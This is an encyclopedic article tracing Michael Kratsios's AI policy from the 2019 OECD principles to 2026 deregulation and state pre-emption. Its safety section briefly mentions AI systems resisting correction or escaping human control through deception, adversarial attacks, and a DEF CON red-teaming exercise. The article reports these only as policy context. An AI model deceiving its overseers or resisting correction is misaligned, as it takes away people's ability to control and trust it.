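# Michael Kratsios on AI policy, from the OECD principles of 2019 to "AI dominance" in 2025

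## Kratsios's two offices and the principles he endorsed in Paris

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in both of Donald Trump's administrations. In the first, he became Chief Technology Officer (CTO) of the United States. In the second, he directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work in those fields. In May 2019 he announced American support for the OECD's AI principles, the first that governments had agreed among themselves. Since 2025 he has helped write a strategy for American dominance in AI and has argued against international control of the technology.

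In the questionnaire he filed with the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, Kratsios listed a politics degree from Princeton, a short spell as an analyst at Barclays, and about seven years at Peter Thiel's investment firms, ending as principal and chief of staff of Thiel Capital. He joined the White House in 2017 as deputy CTO and became CTO in August 2019. From July 2020 until the administration ended in January 2021, he was also the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering, with a budget he put at $60 billion. He then spent four years as a managing director of Scale AI, a company whose contractors review and label the data that developers use to train AI models. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that had examined him, voted in favour, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log *Tuesday,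 March 25, 2025* (2025).

### What the two posts can decide

Both White House posts are advisory. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the section that follows it, the OSTP director's main function is to advise the president on the technical side of issues that reach the highest level of government. The director also helps the White House budget office review research spending and helps the president coordinate federal research. The CTO ranks below the director. The president may appoint up to four associate directors, with the Senate's consent, and may give one of them the title of CTO. Associate directors do the work the director assigns.

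Neither job includes the power to write rules for companies or run another agency. In 2025 Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Kratsios whether he would oppose the firing of AI experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. He replied, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), that OSTP "does not have hiring power over government agencies." An OSTP official can draft executive orders, budget priorities, and guidance that another office will sign, but how much of a draft survives depends on access to the president.

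Kratsios is both director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and an assistant to the president. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, notes that some presidents give the director this second title, which needs no Senate vote and can bring extra status and access. Its holder also manages the cabinet-level council that coordinates science policy across agencies. Kratsios therefore has a higher standing than Kelvin Droegemeier, his superior in Trump's first term, had as director from 2019. Droegemeier held only the first title, as the American Institute of Physics noted when Trump announced his choice.

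Kratsios's rank in the earlier period understated his role, though. OSTP had no director until January 2019, and FedScoop's *Trump to nominate Michael Kratsios to U.S. CTO role* described the deputy CTO as the office's de facto leader for much of the two years before his nomination. Senator Brian Schatz, in written questions to Kratsios, cited reports that the office had 35 staff in July 2017, down from 135 under the previous administration.

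Accounts of the Paris announcement often get Kratsios's title wrong. MIT Technology Review called him America's "recently appointed CTO" at the time. Trump had announced the nomination in March 2019, but under the White House notice, Kratsios would become an associate director of OSTP before the president designated him CTO. The Senate confirmed him as associate director in August, by unanimous consent, as Next TV's *Senate Confirms New Trump Administration CTO* reported. When he spoke in Paris in May, he was deputy assistant to the president, deputy CTO and a nominee still waiting for his hearing. A nominee has good reason to keep close to the president's line, so the speech may not fully reflect his personal views.

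### The OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based forum where mostly rich democracies compare policies and agree on standards. It had 36 members in 2019, not including China. Its governing Council can adopt Decisions, which bind the members, and Recommendations, which do not. The AI principles are a Recommendation. The explanatory notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe such a text as a "political commitment" that the other members expect each adhering government to do its best to carry out.

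Such texts can still have effects. In its announcement the OECD (2019) pointed to its older privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society worked on the AI text, meeting four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. The 36 members signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for the usually reported total of 42 countries. In June the leaders of the G20, which does include China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the text.

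The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, from the Harvard centre that had two people in the expert group, gives the five principles in their short 2019 form. In substance they are these:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Designers should build systems that respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as a way for humans to intervene.
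3. There should be enough openness about AI systems for people to understand the outcomes and challenge them.
4. Systems must work robustly, securely and safely throughout their lives, with continual assessment and management of potential risks.
5. Those who develop, deploy or operate AI should answer for its proper functioning.

Five recommendations to governments follow. Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* listed them: support investment in research, foster digital infrastructure and the sharing of data, ensure a policy environment that opens the way to trustworthy AI, give people skills and help workers through the transition, and co-operate across borders. (The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the whole text in May 2024, adding among other things misinformation, misuse and people's ability to override or shut down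 a harmful system. Kratsios was then at Scale AI, and what he had endorsed was the 2019 version.)

Nearly all the demanding language is in the first list, and it applies mainly to the people who build and run AI systems. Governments agree to promote those principles but choose how, and none of the five recommendations requires them to pass a new law. So an administration that disliked regulation could sign without contradicting itself.

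Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but said joining was undeniably better than staying out, and credited Kratsios's influence for the decision. The description is fair to the first principle but less so to the third, because a right to challenge the output of an AI system would be expensive for companies if a legislature wrote it into law. No signatory had promised to pass such a law, so American support is weak evidence of how far Kratsios, or anyone else in the administration, wanted such duties to go.

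### The speech

LittleSis, a public database about people in power, has a full copy of the speech. The archived site of the Trump White House quotes two sentences of it and press reports quote a few more, and the wording matches except for a hyphen. Kratsios almost certainly spoke on 21 May 2019, although the White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* lists the remarks under 22 May, the day the principles were adopted. He told his audience that the principles would come out "tomorrow", his Senate questionnaire gives the date as 21 May, and the National Observer (2019) printed a photograph of his welcome at OECD headquarters on that day.

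Kratsios began by saying that the United States was always ready to work with its closest allies, and that "for the first time in history" America and like-minded democracies would commit to common AI principles. He described the purpose as "innovative, safe, and trustworthy" development. He praised the text because it would "strengthen public trust, protect civil liberties, and remain true to democratic principles", which he listed as freedom, the rule of law, privacy, intellectual property, "free, fair, and reciprocal markets" and the dignity of the individual. Two of these six principles are commercial, and reciprocal markets were more a theme of Trump's trade policy than of AI ethics.

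Kratsios said the OECD countries "stand together in unleashing AI innovation" and that their text called for "flexible, light touch policy environments". The second phrase is his own interpretation. The nearest OECD recommendation, on opening the way to trustworthy AI, is friendly to business but leaves open how heavy the rules should be. He said the OECD worked best when it gathered facts, did research and brought different parties together, and that research on hard questions should come before any suggestion of regulation. He added that countries with different legal traditions would naturally differ in their approach to technology policy. He welcomed the OECD as a place to compare notes and agree on values, but gave it no supervisory role.

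Kratsios argued for restraint in regulation more fully than for anything else in the speech. "Government should only serve to enable our brightest minds, not weigh them down," he said. He warned that a rush to "onerous and duplicative regulations" would "cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments" with different values, though he did not name China. He also said governments should avoid "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition" and should fit their policies to AI's actual effects. He argued that they could collect evidence of those effects only by letting innovation go ahead first.

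Kratsios argued that good rules need evidence of harm and that this evidence comes from use, so use has to come first. For many products this is sensible. A regulator who had tried to write the rules for mobile phones in the 1980s would have got most of them wrong, and Kratsios himself cited the cellphone as a case of benefits that nobody foresaw. The weak point is the claim that evidence comes from use. Some evidence comes from testing before release, and some harms are bad enough that a government would not want to learn of them from experience. The fourth OECD principle, which he was there to endorse, calls for continual assessment of *potential* risks, but the word "risk" does not occur in his speech. His argument is compatible with the principle if developers do the assessing and governments wait for results, and that is probably how he reconciled them, though he did not say so.

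### The American AI Initiative

Kratsios presented the principles as an extension of existing US policy. On 11 February 2019 Trump had created the American AI Initiative by Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order directed agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more federal data and models to outside researchers, give AI projects more time on government supercomputers and favour AI in fellowships and training. NIST had 180 days to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. The budget office had the same time to tell regulators how to approach AI, which led to the guidance of 2020. The order provided no new money, so agencies were to set aside suitable sums from what Congress gave them.

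In Paris, Kratsios called this the boldest action America had ever taken on AI. He described its main parts and told the audience that they "should sound familiar", and they do resemble the OECD's recommendations to governments.

| The Initiative, as Kratsios summarised it | Nearest OECD recommendation to governments |
|---|---|
| Prioritise AI research across government | Support public and private investment in research |
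| Open up data and other resources | Foster digital infrastructure and data sharing |
| Support education and job opportunities | Give people skills and help workers through the transition |
| Foster trustworthiness | Open the way to trustworthy AI |
| Promote international engagement | Co-operate across borders and sectors |

Trump's order matches the five principles less closely. It contains repeated commitments to civil liberties, privacy and "American values", but nothing on letting people challenge an AI system's output or on holding its makers to account. Kratsios's summary also left out the order's aim of opening foreign markets to American AI companies while protecting the country's technological advantage from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". A separate section required a plan for that protection within 120 days and allowed officials to classify the plan. Competition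 for the lead in AI was thus American policy three months before the Paris speech, although Kratsios spoke more about shared values to his audience of allies.

Other officials described the agreement similarly. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, written for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, Alexander (2019) tied it to the executive order and valued the OECD as a place to "promote a pro-innovation agenda". Kratsios continued to cite the principles after the summer. In a Fox Business interview quoted later in 2019 by HSToday, a homeland-security news site, he said there were two ethical approaches to AI in the world and that Western liberal democracies had signed on to one of them, the OECD principles.

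### A change of view, of emphasis or of government policy

In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. The statement seems to reverse his Paris speech, and he may have changed his mind in the seven years between them, as the technology changed enormously and he spent four years at an AI company. But the Paris speech already warned about regulation, described a rivalry with authoritarian states and gave international bodies a modest role, so he may have kept his beliefs and changed which of them he put first. It may also be that the government's position changed and he followed it because his job is to state it.

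In early 2025, Kratsios evidently saw no conflict between his OECD work and Trump's goal of technological dominance. In his Senate questionnaire, he cited the OECD work as a qualification for the new job, writing that he had "helped shape the world's first intergovernmental AI policy guidelines." In his opening statement to the same committee, *Statement of Michael J.K. Kratsios* (2025), he quoted Trump on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

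It is hard to distinguish Kratsios's own views from those of his office in the Paris speech. He said "I" three times, twice while greeting his hosts and once to bring up the American AI Initiative. In the passages on policy he said "we" or "the United States". What he helped to draft, and what the government then did with it, are better evidence of his position than the adjectives he chose for an audience of allies.

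## Rules for companies: from light-touch guidance to deregulation

On 7 January 2020, less than eight months after Paris, OSTP published ten draft principles for federal agencies that were considering regulating companies' use of AI. They were a draft of the guidance that Trump's 2019 order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue in coordination with OSTP. *White House Proposes U.S. AI Regulatory Principles* (Wright, 2020) reprinted OSTP's press release, which set out three goals: public engagement, trustworthy AI and limits on "regulatory overreach". Kratsios presented the principles as the first of their kind in the world. Russell Vought, the head of OMB, signed the final version as memorandum M-21-06 on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election.

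### The guidance of 2020

Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies these principles to consider:

1. **Public trust in AI.** Rules should promote reliable, robust and trustworthy applications.
2. **Public participation.** People must have ample chance to comment on a proposed rule.
3. **Scientific integrity and information quality.** An agency should explain the public need for a rule and support it with good evidence.
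4. **Risk assessment and management.** Agencies should decide which risks are acceptable, and need not reduce every risk they can foresee.
5. **Benefits and costs.** The reckoning should cover the full effects on society, including those of not using AI.
6. **Flexibility.** Rules should set standards of performance and leave technical design to companies.
7. **Fairness and non-discrimination.** Agencies should ask whether an application adds to unlawful discrimination or reduces it.
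8. **Disclosure and transparency.** Companies may, for instance, have to tell people when they are dealing with AI.
9. **Safety and security.** Systems should operate as intended and withstand attack.
10. **Interagency coordination.** Agencies should share experience and keep their policies consistent.

Fairness, transparency and safety carry over from the OECD text, but Vought asked regulators to consider them before writing a rule. None of the ten principles imposed a new duty on companies.

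An agency that wanted to regulate had to start by identifying the problem, such as a market failure or a threat to privacy, and checking whether federal, state or local rules already dealt with it. Next it had to consider doing without a new rule, by publishing guidance, running a pilot programme with waivers from existing rules, or relying on voluntary industry standards. If a rule still seemed necessary, the agency had to compare the alternatives and estimate their benefits and costs, in money where possible. It also had to compare the AI system with whatever it would replace. If an application lowered a risk that people already faced, the rules "presumably should permit that application". Rules were to be stricter where the risk was higher, and OMB's regulatory review office would examine significant drafts before they took effect.

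Under a precautionary approach, a regulator acts before there is firm proof of harm. Vought told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach "that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and so deprives society of their benefits. Read strictly, this forbids very little, since hardly anyone defends an impossible standard. But under the fourth principle he also warned against "unnecessarily precautionary" regulation, and officials who wanted to delay regulating could cite either passage.

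Under the memorandum, agencies could also use their powers in some circumstances against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stood in the way of a national market. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption. An agency can do this only with authority from Congress, and it usually has to write a federal rule. An administration that disliked federal rules was therefore unlikely to use pre-emption often, and Vought advised agencies to consider leaving a matter alone where a single national standard was not essential.

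Between January and November, the text became more favourable to regulation in some places and less so in others. The final version added a sentence to Vought's draft saying that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" could help American companies compete, and it said more about explaining AI decisions to ordinary people. But Vought also added a warning against mandates that would harm innovation, and required a preference for voluntary standards that the draft had only recommended. He dropped a sentence that had expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI from the guidance, though the focus remained on narrow, task-specific systems.

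### The case for the principles and the case against

Kratsios defended the draft principles in a Bloomberg article on the day of their release. In the excerpt the White House republished as *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), he wrote that people worried about data privacy, big technology companies and China's authoritarian use of AI wondered whether they had to choose between the technology and their moral compass. He called this "a false choice" and said that innovators and officials, guided by the principles, would deal with the ethical questions as the technology spread. At a press briefing reported by MIT Technology Review, he gave a more commercial reason, saying that guidance would reduce companies' uncertainty about how their own government planned to treat AI.

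Critics doubted that such general principles could guide anybody. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told Kratsios in a letter that they were "gauzy generalities". According to his office's *Bennet Criticizes Trump Administration's Lack of Seriousness to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2020), he thought them so vague that they might increase local regulation, invite endless lawsuits from industry and give the White House "an effective veto" over any agency's rule. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, had said that the principles were deliberately broad so that each agency could write rules to suit its own sector.

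The principles did not create the veto, though it is a fair worry. MIT Technology Review noted that OSTP had no authority to reject a regulation. OMB's review office was already a gatekeeper for significant rules, and the principles gave it more questions to ask about them.

Knight (2020), in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, raised a different problem, that the principles might deter regulation just when many people thought it necessary. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* developed the point after the final version came out. It praised the sector-by-sector approach and the attention to risk, and accepted the ten headings, but objected to making agencies work through them as a checklist before issuing any new rule. The guidance supports this criticism, since it required agencies to document the need for a rule, the alternatives and the costs,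 but did not require them to justify inaction. R. David Edelman of MIT was more hopeful, calling the process a "regulatory sieve" and a reasonable attempt at quality control.

Neither side's view of the guidance got much of a test, because agencies' plans for following it were not due until 17 May 2021, when Joe Biden had been president for nearly four months.

### Europe as the model to avoid

In January 2020, OSTP also said that "Europe and our allies should avoid heavy handed innovation-killing models" and should consider something like the American approach, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*.

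The European Commission published its own ideas in a white paper that February. The next day, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Kratsios said the paper "clumsily attempts to bucket" AI as either high-risk or not, according to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy Compared to U.S* (2020). He wanted a spectrum, with different rules for a drone and for a medical diagnostic program. He also said that some kinds of AI would need "heavy regulatory scrutiny", that the United States was prepared to provide it, and that the two sides had a lot in common. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software industry group, thought it was too early to contrast the two approaches. He said that the white paper contained no rules yet and that its two categories were not unusual, since American regulators also had special procedures for software in medical devices.

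By January 2026 Kratsios had stopped mentioning common ground. Ahead of the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told NBC News that overly burdensome regulations such as the EU's AI Act were "an absolute disaster" and that he would keep saying so to his European counterparts.

Kratsios first criticized a non-binding white paper, but his later target, the AI Act, is a law adopted in 2024. The Act also has more than two categories: it bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most alone. That is closer to the spectrum he asked for in 2020, so his objection can no longer be mainly about crude sorting and is instead about how much the rules demand.

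### The AI Action Plan

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The 2019 order had used "sustain and enhance" about the country's "leadership position".

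The new order gave the holders of three posts 180 days to write an action plan: the president's assistant for science and technology (Kratsios's second title), the special adviser for AI and crypto (David Sacks), and the national security adviser (Marco Rubio by the time the plan appeared). They also had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. The 2020 guidance contained general advice to review outdated rules, but nothing aimed at a predecessor's work in this way.

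The White House received over 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The number shows wide interest but is weak evidence of support. The request for comments asked how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, so anyone who wanted stricter rules had to argue against its premise.

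Kratsios and his colleagues published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. It has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres, and leading in international diplomacy and security. (The second and third matter less for the regulation of companies, and the plan also has measures on testing AI for risks.) The deregulatory part opens the first pillar, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Its main measures are these:

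- OSTP asks businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and works with agencies to act on the answers.
- OMB works with all agencies to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that unnecessarily hinder AI.
- Agencies with money to spend on AI consider a state's regulatory climate before they award it.
- The Federal Communications Commission examines whether state AI laws interfere with its own duties.
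- The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, reviews investigations and orders from the Biden years that burden AI innovation.

The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Few federal AI rules for companies existed yet, because Congress had passed no general AI law and much of Biden's order consisted of instructions to agencies. With little to repeal, the administration also had to look for burdens in older rules written without AI in mind, and in the states.

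### Older rules and the SANDBOX Act

OSTP began reviewing older rules in September 2025. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public to name, by 27 October, federal laws, regulations and procedures that held AI back. OSTP argued that most of them were written for systems run by people, in which a person makes a decision and can explain it, a person is liable for it, or the product stays the same after a regulator has tested it.

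OSTP sorted the barriers by what it would take to fix them. If a rule fits AI badly, an agency can often meet the rule's purpose by granting a waiver or running a pilot. If a statute requires a human decision-maker, Congress may have to change it. If nobody knows how an old rule applies, clearer guidance may be enough. Some rules hinder AI directly, and OSTP's example was guidance that stops federal workers from using it on their computers. OSTP also included obstacles that are not rules, such as a shortage of trained staff.

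The notice is more moderate than the plan behind it. OSTP wrote that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation" and that suitable rules build public trust and so speed adoption. Vought made nearly the same argument under his first principle in 2020, and he included waivers and pilots among his alternatives to regulation. Unlike in 2020, however, officials in 2025 had to defend existing rules as well as proposals for new ones.

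Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a permanent system of waivers. He introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025, the day Kratsios testified about the Action Plan to one of the committee's subcommittees. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. Under Cruz's bill, an AI company could apply for a two-year waiver from a federal rule, renewable up to a total of ten years, if it explained the risks and how it would limit them. Kratsios spoke in favour of the approach, and the Action Plan had already recommended sandboxes. He also had an institutional interest, because the bill would give OSTP, an advisory office, a direct say in which rules apply to which companies. OSTP would run the programme and hear appeals from companies that an agency had turned down.

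### Pressure on the states

Cruz had earlier tried to use a moratorium in Trump's large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, Construction Dive reported. Three weeks later, the Action Plan took up part of the idea by attaching conditions to federal funding. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) quoted the plan's position that AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Kratsios and his colleagues did not define the difference between the two.

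Trump went further in an executive order of 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including money for broadband, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional. Trump therefore also told Kratsios and Sacks to draft recommendations for a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws.

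Kratsios appeared before a House science subcommittee on 14 January 2026, while that draft was still in preparation. He faced an objection about who has the right to regulate. Roll Call noted that earlier attempts at pre-emption had failed because both Democrats and Republicans defended the authority of the states. Kratsios gave few details of what the administration would propose. This was a weak reply, since the order had threatened states with lawsuits before anyone in Congress could see the national standard that was to replace state laws.

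The White House released its four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March. Kratsios and Sacks prepared its 27 recommendations, which leave oversight to existing agencies, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). They wanted Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new regulator, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. The framework also covers child protection, intellectual property, free speech and jobs. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) notes that it does not address other major questions of AI policy.

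Kratsios defended it on two grounds that week. He said companies needed certainty about how they could develop products, which was "something that only Congress can provide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026). He had also offered companies certainty in 2020, but through guidance to agencies. His second argument was that states would keep authority over some areas, such as child safety and their own purchases of AI, as Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take' on state AI* (2026) reported. This only partly answers the objection about state authority, because many state legislators want to write laws on developers' liability to the general public.

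In June the administration offered to support federal online-safety laws in exchange for pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital copies of people, and age verification. These would put new federal duties on technology companies, so the White House was evidently willing to accept more regulation to get a single set of national rules. By then Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a House bill that would pre-empt state laws for only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

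Lawsuits have proved slow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group that favours pre-emption by Congress, pointed out that each suit can challenge only one law and that the plaintiff must prove it unconstitutional. In Colorado the Justice Department relied on a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. State legislators meanwhile replaced the disputed statute with a new bill, which the foundation expected the governor to sign. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that other states were still legislating.

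The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's online explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*. State AI laws therefore remain in force unless a court blocks them or a legislature changes them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November.

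### One diagnostic tool under both approaches

A developer of software that marks likely tumours on chest scans may want to keep retraining it with new images after hospitals have bought it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Both sides of the 2020 debate used this kind of product as an example. Reuters' *White House proposes regulatory principles to govern AI use* reported that the White House cited the FDA's work on it to illustrate the principles. Brookings cited it as a field that needed new rules.

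Suppose FDA officials in 2020 wanted a rule on updates after sale. They would first have to show that the existing device rules left a gap, and that guidance or a pilot could not fill it. Then they would compare the program with radiologists working alone. If it missed fewer tumours, the presumption would favour allowing it, but they would also have to ask whether it made new kinds of mistakes and whether a hospital could detect them. A rule could still pass these tests, and for a high-risk product it might be strict.

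In 2025 OSTP gave its own example, "continuously updating AI diagnostic tools." Some existing FDA rules assume that a device changes in distinct steps and that a clinician takes responsibility for each recommendation. A developer could tell OSTP which requirement caused trouble, and the FDA could respond with a waiver or a conditional approval. Under the SANDBOX Act, the developer could apply for the waiver directly. The FDA would still oversee the product and weigh its benefits against its risks.

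Now suppose a state requires the developer to test the program every year for differences in accuracy between racial groups, and makes the developer liable for harm if it fails to do so. Federal device law already overrides some state requirements, depending partly on how the device reached the market. Where it does not, the FDA could have overridden the state under the 2020 guidance only by using its own legal powers, and a new federal rule to do so would have needed the usual cost-benefit analysis.

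Under the December 2025 order, the Justice Department could sue the state without any such analysis, and other agencies could withhold federal money. If Congress enacted the March 2026 framework, the state would probably lose the liability provision. The state could still demand the yearly test from any developer that wanted to sell to its public hospitals, because states would keep control of their own purchasing. Until a court or Congress acts, the developer has to satisfy both the FDA and the state.

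## Safety and risk: their place in his policy in each period

The first Trump administration spoke readily of making AI safe. The White House's archived AI pages give the goal as technology that is "understandable, trustworthy, robust, and safe". The administration pursued this goal mainly by funding research on problems that AI already had at the time.

### What "safe" meant in the first term

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme to find machine-learning methods that could explain their outputs to users and still perform well. The National Science Foundation and Amazon jointly funded work on fairness. DARPA also funded defences against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data, tampers with its algorithm or feeds it inputs designed to fool it.

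The White House's list of attacks ended with those that "exploit flaws in AI system goals". This comes close to what researchers call alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers intended, except that here an outsider exploits the flaw. The White House did not discuss a capable system that does harm by pursuing a bad goal on its own, or that resists correction. The omission was understandable in 2020, when the best language models could write a passable page but could not work unsupervised for an hour.

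On 3 December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI, including accuracy, security, transparency and accountability. It used "safe" to mean that a system should withstand faults, manipulation and malicious use. Agencies had to list their uses of AI, monitor them, and have a way to switch off any system that stopped behaving as intended. The order did not apply to defence and national security systems, and it put no duties on companies. For the agency uses it covered, it went further on accountability than the 2019 order.

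### Biden's order and the Scale AI years

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after Kratsios had left government, and politicians began to ask about much larger dangers. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of their safety tests. Biden's officials then set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of a model from the AI company Anthropic, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

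Scale AI, where Kratsios worked throughout this period, took an active part in safety testing. In August 2023 it supplied the platform for a public exercise at the DEF CON hackers' conference, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. A month later it was one of eight companies that joined Biden's voluntary commitments, which included testing models before release and sharing information about their risks. In 2024 its researchers helped the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, write a set of questions to test models for knowledge useful in making biological or chemical weapons. The AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first outside evaluator in February 2025, after Trump had picked Kratsios for OSTP.

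Scale sold testing as a service, so it had a commercial reason to support all this, and none of it shows what Kratsios thought. He has drawn on his years there in public to explain his ideas about exporting AI, but he hardly mentions them when he discusses safety. At most, those years make it unlikely that he returned to government thinking tests of dangerous capabilities were pointless.

### The argument at CSIS

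Kratsios set out his view of safety policy on 30 July 2025, a week after the AI Action Plan appeared, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he began by saying that under Biden "fear was what led almost all of their policy decisions". His main example was the reporting threshold, which he called a number "pulled out of thin air". He said that more than 33 models had already passed it.

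Kratsios had a point about the threshold, because computing power grows quickly and a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer the most advanced. But Biden had made the threshold provisional and let the Commerce Department replace it, and developers that crossed it had to file reports but could continue their work. Kratsios's count of models above the threshold was probably wrong as well. The research group Epoch AI had found about 30 models above a tenth of that level, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and he may have confused the two thresholds.

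He then said that "no one could really define what safety was". For some people, he said, it meant diversity, equity and inclusion, and for others it meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biden's order covered subjects from weapons to civil rights and workers, so a listener could fairly ask what connected them. But it was quite specific about advanced models, defining the models of concern by three examples of serious danger: helping non-experts to make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

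Kratsios also accused Biden's officials of being "manically obsessed with existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and ignoring everything else. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about DEI, because an administration that cared only about extinction would not have devoted much of its longest AI order to discrimination and jobs. His criticism makes more sense as two separate objections, that Biden's officials took remote dangers too seriously and that they used "safety" as a cover for social policy he disliked.

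Kratsios said that testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was a very important federal responsibility, comparable to protecting the country from other threats. He also gave a practical reason for the government to do this testing. A specialist has to try to draw dangerous answers out of a model to find out whether it can help with a biological weapon, and the government already employs such specialists, particularly at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

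Kratsios objected to letting this work become the "dominant driving force" of AI policy. The Action Plan, he said, contained it as one item among some 90 others and did not exist to eliminate existential risk. This argument about priority depends on how likely and how bad the danger is. One item in 90 may be about right if a disaster is very unlikely, but if one is fairly likely, the number of other items doesn't matter, because a catastrophe would also wreck the benefits they were meant to bring. Kratsios did not estimate the danger or say what the government should do if its specialists found that a model could help somebody build a weapon. A policy led by safety and one led by innovation would be most likely to differ in that case.

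Finally, Kratsios wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work on the science of measurement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the AI Safety Institute that name in June 2025. Kratsios said that having a biologist question a model gives some sort of answer, but that nobody knew whether the method could be scaled up or standardized across countries. Good standards would also help ordinary customers. For instance, a bank could check that a model would not leak its clients' data. Many safety researchers would agree that the measurements are poor, and the disagreement is over whether to wait for better ones before asking anything of developers.

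### The Action Plan on frontier risks

The Action Plan takes the dangers more seriously than Kratsios's tone at CSIS suggested. It says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models (the most capable ones) for these risks, in partnership with developers and other agencies, which is a bigger job than measurement science. CAISI was also to look for security flaws and hidden access in foreign models, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

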